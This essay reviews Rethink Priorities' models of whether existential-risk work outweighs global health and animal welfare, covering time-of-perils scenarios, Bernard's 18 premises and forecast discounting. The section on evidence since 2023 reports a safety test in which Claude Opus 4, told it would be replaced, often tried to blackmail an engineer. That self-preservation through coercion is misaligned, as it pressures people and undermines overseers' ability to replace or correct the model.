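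Muñoz Morán guesses that persistence rarely exceeds 50 years. Politics and technology wear effects away, and somebody else might have taken the same step a few years later anyway. This is a guess with no data behind it, but it limits the results less than one might expect. At 50 years, the cubic time-of-perils scenario still yields 546,000 present-day years. (The report's text gives a maximum of two billion, and says that cubic growth makes a time of perils 11 million times as valuable as constant value does. Its table supports 546,000 and about 6 million.)

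### Finite, but still enormous

The expected value is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the universe lasts forever. Risk never falls below some positive level, so the chance of survival shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each year. Linear, quadratic and cubic growth in value all slow down in percentage terms, so the chance of survival eventually shrinks faster than value grows, and distant years add almost nothing to the total.

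From this Muñoz Morán concludes that "any minuscule credence" in one scenario "won't overshadow the collective view". That doesn't follow, because a finite number can still be large enough to dominate an average. At 1% credence, a time of perils with cubic growth contributes 546 present-day years, while constant risk and value contributes 0.0005 if it gets the other 99%. A credence of about one in 110 million in the cubic scenario is enough to double the total. Only three other scenarios could outweigh the 546 years if they took the remaining 99%, and all three combine falling risk with cubic or logistic growth.

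The finite values also depend on certainty about the risk floor. In a comment titled *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a reader pointed out that the default risk after the perils, one in 10,000 per year, leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years, which practically rules out a long-lived civilization in advance. Muñoz Morán replied that the same annual risk means a 99% chance of surviving each century, which may not seem pessimistic, and said he had no strong intuition about risk over millennia.

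Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities post cited researcher Carl Shulman's guess that long-run extinction risk is one in a million per century. With that floor, the time-of-perils scenario with constant value would yield roughly 90 present-day years of value instead of 0.009, so the increase doesn't require value to grow.

A third suggestion was to assume that the risk per century is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, the expected value of the future is infinite even if every century is worth the same. Muñoz Morán accepts that other assumptions can bring infinities back, and suggests that physical limits, such as the heat death of the universe, might rule them out. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, explores how to extend expected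 value theory to futures whose expected value is undefined.

The models don't settle whether x-risk work has astronomical expected value. That leaves the questions of how likely the favorable scenarios are and whether a small probability of one should decide the matter.

### Eighteen premises

Thorstad put aside the fourth argument, that AI will end the time of perils. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines this argument, which Bernard breaks into four main claims and 18 premises.

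- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it. The six premises here, most of them from a report by Joe Carlsmith, include that capable planning AI is feasible, that aligned AI (AI that acts as people intend) is much harder to build than misaligned AI, and that some misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity.
- Aligned AI will bring risk down to a very low level and keep it there. This takes five premises. The AI must be able to solve the other existential risks and stop misaligned rivals, it must stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of bad actors, and no unknown danger can be waiting.
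- The future will be long, large and good. The five premises concern how much value AI creates, how well people, animals and digital minds fare, and whether aliens get in the way.
- Morality makes that future overwhelmingly important. Value must add up across lives, and future lives can't lose much of their weight merely for being far off.

Bernard gives no probability for any single premise but thinks it reasonable to put the probability of the whole case below 1%. To illustrate, if all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. At 50% each, it is 0.0004%. The result is very sensitive to these probabilities, though. At 90% each, it is 15%, and it falls below 1% only when the typical premise is less than about 77% likely.

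Bernard acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities of so many premises can make almost anything look improbable. The premises are probably correlated, since an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. Some premises may be unnecessary. One commenter noted that the case works even if AI is the only serious risk, and Bernard agreed. Happy digital minds are needed only for the largest versions of the future. If a fixed discount made every future life worth 1% of a present one, the total value would still be immense. Bernard also said in the comments that only the four main claims are required. If those claims are independent, their joint probability is 32% at 75% each and about 6% at 50% each. Other ways of reaching safety, without AI, would raise the overall probability further.

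Other premises might be harder to satisfy than they appear in the list. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or much less good, with little in between. If many middling futures are possible, improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter as much as ensuring survival.

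### Is it fanatical to act on a 1% chance?

Bernard warns that relying on this case requires being comfortable with small probabilities, and perhaps even fanaticism. But 1% is not tiny in the way that makes Pascal's mugging absurd. You would have a mole removed if a doctor told you it had a 1% chance of being cancerous.

The 1% is only the chance that the world is of the right kind. The project must also prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen. With a risk of 20% per century, the chance of extinction in the next five years is about 1.1%, and reducing that chance by one ten-thousandth of its value lowers it by about one in a million. Multiplying by the 1% gives the project roughly a one in 90 million chance of securing the great future. A single donor who pays for part of the project has a smaller chance. These chances are small mostly because the project is small, and certainty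 about the time of perils would only raise the project's chance to about one in a million. Whether the bet is fanatical therefore depends more on whether one judges a single grant or the combined work of everyone trying to reduce the risk than on how likely the time of perils is.

The charge of fanaticism is much stronger if each of the 18 premises is only 50% likely. Credence in the cubic scenario is then 0.0004%, but the scenario still contributes about 0.2 present-day years, some 400 times the value under constant risk and value. A scenario with a four-in-a-million chance of being true would then settle the choice, even before accounting for the chance that the project fails.

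### The evidence from AI since 2023

Some of the premises about present danger have gained support. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Growth has been faster since. Capable planning agents are therefore much less speculative than they were when Bernard wrote.

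Bernard also found little evidence in 2023 that public models sought power. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that a newer system would replace it, and often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice besides blackmail and accepting replacement. Attempted blackmail falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, but it is the kind of misbehavior that would be expected if the premises were true.

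Nobody has tested the claim that aligned AI would keep every existential risk very low for thousands of years, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Bernard said in the comments that credences about this group of premises felt the most fragile, and that "no unknown unknowns" seemed the least plausible of them. These premises also matter most in the models. Evidence that AI is dangerous raises r, but under constant risk and value, a higher r does not increase the value of reducing risk by a given fraction. Unless there is also reason to expect lasting safety afterwards, such evidence suggests that the future will be short.

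## Trial data and cost estimates: how much weight long-range forecasts deserve

The extinction models give a benefit predicted for the year 12,000 the same weight as one predicted for next year. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard asks how much less weight the distant prediction deserves. His data come from eight randomized trials in development economics, including trials of cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. Researchers followed the participants for 5 to 20 years.

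### Checking forecasts against trials

Bernard sets aside what the trials eventually found and predicts the later results from the earlier ones. He uses a statistical method called the surrogate index, which has three steps:

1. Take a separate dataset that follows other people for years, and fit a model that predicts their later outcomes, such as income, from their early ones.
2. Apply the model to the early outcomes of the people in the trial.
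3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average for the treated group. The difference is the forecast of the program's long-run effect.

He then compares each forecast with the effect the trial found, both in standard deviations. The forecasts were 0.047 too low on average, so he adds that amount to each, leaving only random error, or noise.

Long-range questions might be easier than short-range ones, which would hide any loss of accuracy. Bernard therefore compares forecasts of the same result made at different horizons. For example, he can predict deworming's ten-year effect on income from two years of data or from six. In these comparisons, the squared error grows by 0.0009 per year of horizon. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, which includes zero, so accuracy may not decline at all over the 20 years.

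To work out what this implies for a donor, Rethink Priorities uses Duncan Webb's model of Bayesian updating, in which a person combines a prior belief with a new forecast according to how reliable each is. The forecast for year t gets this weight:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + forecast variance at t)

The remaining weight goes to the prior belief. Bernard centers this prior on zero, reasoning that a randomly chosen project probably has no net effect. If the prior and the forecast have equal variances, a forecast benefit of 1 becomes an estimate of 0.5. He sets the prior variance to 0.054, the variance of the true effects in the trials.

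If noise keeps growing at the same rate, a forecast t years ahead deserves a weight of about 1/(1 + 0.016t). The weight falls to 38% after a century, 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. The study's introduction puts the 10% and 1% points at 1,600 and 18,000 years, without explanation. Bernard's detailed results support the shorter times, which also follow from the variances he reports. The longer times fit the same formula if noise grows about a third as fast, so they are probably left over from an earlier calculation.

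### What the discount does to a long future

Suppose a project yields a benefit of 1 every year for a million years. Weighted this way, the total is not a million but

(1/0.016) × ln(1 + 0.016 × 1,000,000) ≈ 600

The first century contributes about 60 of this, so the distant future still counts for nine times as much, down from ten thousand times. Extending the benefit to a billion years adds only about 430 more.

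Growth in a benefit can offset the discount. After the first few centuries the weight is roughly 62/t, so the discounted value of a benefit stays constant if the benefit grows in proportion to time and rises every year if it grows faster. In the time-of-perils scenario with cubic growth, these weights would cut the gain about 500-fold, from 54,600 present-day years to roughly 110. That is still a very large return on a tiny cut in risk.

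All of this depends on how noise grows beyond the 20 years of data. Bernard tries two other curves, chosen for illustration. The last column extends his results to the million-year example.

| Noise grows in proportion to | Weight reaches 10% | Weight reaches 1% | A million years of benefit count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t^1.5 | 68 years | 337 years | 38 |
| t | 561 years | 6,168 years | 600 |
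| t^0.67 | 13,276 years | 484,318 years | 16,500 |

The trial data are not enough to distinguish between these curves. The trials are also an unusual sample, since researchers may be more eager to follow up programs that worked well early on, and the effects of those programs may be easier to predict.

Cash grants are also a poor guide to extinction, because a grant's effect can fade in many ways, while extinction is permanent. If humanity dies out in 2040, human welfare in 2540 will be zero, so the only uncertainty is about what a surviving humanity would have been worth. Bernard replies that the model still applies, because one can treat the difference between the two worlds as a yearly stream of value. That's true, but then the relevant noise is in forecasts of civilization's future, and the trials contain no information about that.

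Assuming a constant prior variance matters just as much. Bernard acknowledges that people may be more uncertain about a project's distant effects than its near ones even before they see a forecast. If prior variance grows in proportion to forecast variance, the weight on the forecast never falls. If prior variance starts at 0.054 and rises by the same amount each year as forecast variance, the weight falls only to one half.

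A commenter on *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, apparently Vasco Grilo, called constant variance the study's most questionable assumption and guessed that the two variances grow together. But Grilo had argued under Bernard's post that prior variance should shrink over time, making the discount steeper, because an action can probably change the world more in 10 years than in 10 million. Bernard agreed that the choice of prior deserved more work but wasn't sure it was crucial.

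I think each guess suits a different kind of action. A single bell curve can't represent both kinds, because most actions have no effect after a few centuries, while a few, such as preventing extinction, could have growing effects.

### Counting only the next few generations

Another response to doubtful long-range forecasts is to leave them out. In her second report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy counts only the next 120 to 180 years, roughly the lifetimes of her own generation's grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren. She assumes that population and quality of life stay near current levels or rise slightly, and she gives animals no value when estimating what preventing extinction is worth.

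Duffy models 12 versions of a $100 million project. Each has a 20% or 90% chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 55% or 90% chance of lowering it. Success lowers the risk by between 0.5 and 1,000 basis points per $1 billion, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

A rough calculation reproduces Duffy's results. Eight billion people living for 150 years make 1.2 trillion years of life, so reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth 120 million years. If that reduction costs $1 billion, it buys 120 years per $1,000. In Duffy's model, the Against Malaria Foundation averts about 19 DALYs per $1,000 and hen campaigns about 1,130. X-risk work therefore matches bednets if $1 billion buys a reduction of about 0.16 basis points, is ten times as good if it buys about 1.6, and matches hen campaigns if it buys nearly 10.

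Five of the scenarios seem plausible to Duffy. They avert between 13 and 200 DALYs per $1,000, from slightly worse than bednets to ten times as good. Four more are "possible yet not conservative", and the best of them averts 844, or 44 times as many as bednets. Only three scenarios beat hen campaigns. She calls all three implausible, and they reduce risk by 50 basis points or more per $1 billion in expectation. If hens' capacity for welfare is only 0.01 to 0.04 of a human's, hen campaigns drop to 73 DALYs, and the better plausible scenarios avert up to three times as many.

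Duffy counts causes as competitive if their cost-effectiveness estimates differ by less than a factor of ten, since the estimates are so rough. By that standard, x-risk work competes with global health even if the distant future isn't counted, but it then has no overwhelming lead. Even this result depends on the favorable assumptions that every x-risk project in the model has positive expected value and that one that backfires never does more damage than a success would have prevented.

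### The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities released software that lets people compare causes using their own numbers. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity. For an animal campaign, these quantities include how many animals it reaches, how much it improves their lives and how likely they are to be sentient. For an existential risk project, they include its chances of working or backfiring, the yearly extinction risk in successive eras and the speed at which humanity settles space. The software draws 150,000 combinations of values and randomly determines whether the project succeeds in each one.

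By default, it counts nothing after the year 3023 and limits the population to what Earth can support. Grilo listed the default results, some of which appear below. The existential risk figures vary from run to run.

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Small project against AI misuse | 269,000 |
| Small project against biological risks | 8,915 |
| Very large project on AI misalignment | 1,611 |
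| Cage-free hen campaign | 714 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 397 |
| Minimum for funding by GiveWell, a charity evaluator | 21 |
| Direct cash transfers | 2 |

The top figure is more than a thousand times the figure for the best of Duffy's plausible scenarios, although the time horizon is only about seven times as long. Most of the gap must come from other inputs, presumably guesses about how much risk a dollar can remove. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, told readers to put very little trust in the default values because the team had struggled to agree on them. One critic replied that people would use the defaults anyway, and Shiller conceded that better ones would add a lot of value.

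Extending the time limit makes x-risk work dominate, and the result then depends mainly on when humanity dies out and how fast it expands. The result also becomes very unstable, because a project with a one in 100,000 chance of averting extinction makes a difference in only one or two of the 150,000 runs. If the project backfires in a run where humanity would have expanded quickly, the average across all runs turns negative. The average stabilizes only after billions of runs.

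The software draws each quantity independently, so it misses any correlations between them, and running more simulations can't fix this. If projects are more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would expand fastest, their true expected value could be very negative.

St Jules thought the default time limit of 1,000 years was extremely short for anyone who takes the long-term future seriously, and several times too long for a case that rests on the next few generations. The developers called it a compromise. Zach Stein-Perlman feared that the model would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰ because it left out technologies such as near-light-speed probes. Shiller agreed that the model underestimates the far future but pointed out that users can enter a quintillion minds per star. Another commenter noted that the comparison is lopsided because the model includes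 centuries of benefits from x-risk work but takes the value of global health work as given.

Grilo argued that the measurable effects of global health programs fade within years or decades, so preventing near-term extinction need not make astronomically good futures much more likely. Ryan Greenblatt replied that advanced AI could make the present unusually decisive. As a test case, they discussed whether a global dictatorship would last more than 10 billion years. Greenblatt put the chance at about 5% and Grilo at about one in a million.

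In the extinction models, averting a catastrophe raises the probability that humanity survives to each later year by the same proportion. To reject this assumption, Grilo needs a reason to think that a world that avoids a catastrophe is especially likely to perish or stagnate soon afterwards. The same dangers might well return, but the fading effects of poverty programs are weak evidence that they will.

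Rethink Priorities (2026) has since built a successor, which it uses to divide donations to its new Cross-Cause Fund. At launch, the model combined 14 worldviews, or sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight, give no weight to anything after the first century. A commenter doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon make current projects pointless. Davis replied that the model already cut the value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure he chose after informally asking several people. He added that raising the cut to 90% would not shift much more money to AI.

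The successor's estimates of x-risk work largely assume a time of perils, which Duffy called a weakness. She suggested adding a discount like Bernard's that would treat the 501st year differently from the millionth. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes a simpler approach, in which each worldview has one factor for the chance that effects wash out and another for cluelessness (being unable to tell whether the effects are good or bad). Both factors can differ across six time periods, but the last period covers everything from year 500 onward.

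### Malde's review and the effects on animals

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Malde accepts that x-risk work may be overwhelmingly valuable only if value grows fast, dangerous periods are few and projects have lasting effects, and that these conditions may be unlikely. He also accepts that Duffy's report weakens the fallback argument that x-risk work is worth doing for the next few generations alone. He would still point people toward x-risk work, "albeit with a bit more trepidation".

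Malde hopes that some long-term work avoids these conditions. Because survival may not last the way extinction does, he looks for choices between two states that would both last, such as high or low welfare for artificial minds. If there is only one chance to influence the outcome, it also doesn't matter that somebody else might have done the same work a few years later. Muñoz Morán thanked Malde for the suggestion but did not assess it.

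Work of this kind depends on the improved world lasting, though not on risk falling. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one, so a permanent 10% improvement is worth only 0.4 of a century. Malde's example avoids this limit only if the artificial minds outlive humanity, which he thinks is possible, but then they need lasting safety instead.

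Malde also questions whether global health is a safe alternative, since the people whose lives a charity saves will eat meat, which may harm animals. In a comment on Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, Grilo estimated that the suffering of poultry and other farmed animals reduces the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities by about 9%. That would hardly affect the comparison with existential risk work. But he also estimated that, worldwide, farmed animals' suffering is 4.64 times as great as human happiness. If so, saving an average person's life does more harm than good in the near term.

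When a commenter asked Rethink Priorities for a fuller account of each project's benefits, Shiller agreed that both global health and x-risk work affect animals. He said that modeling such side effects would add a lot of uncertainty, and that the choice of which to include might determine the result. The team therefore counted only the benefits that people traditionally credit to each kind of work, and offered the model as a starting point.

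The successor model also leaves out side effects, and the dispute resumed in the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement. Grilo argued that even cage-free campaigns might do net harm, because they change how much feed hens need, which affects how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. Duffy answered that nobody yet has a framework for estimating such effects or even knows whether they are good or bad. Grilo pointed out that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Nick Laing, another commenter, said he would model neither kind of effect.

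Duffy defended the difference by arguing that researchers already have methods for modeling extinction risk and that people at least agree the end of civilization would be bad. However, people may no longer agree once they count the effects on animals. If Grilo's ratio is right and factory farming continues, another 150 years of human civilization would contain more suffering than happiness, and the x-risk projects in Duffy's few-generations report would have negative value.
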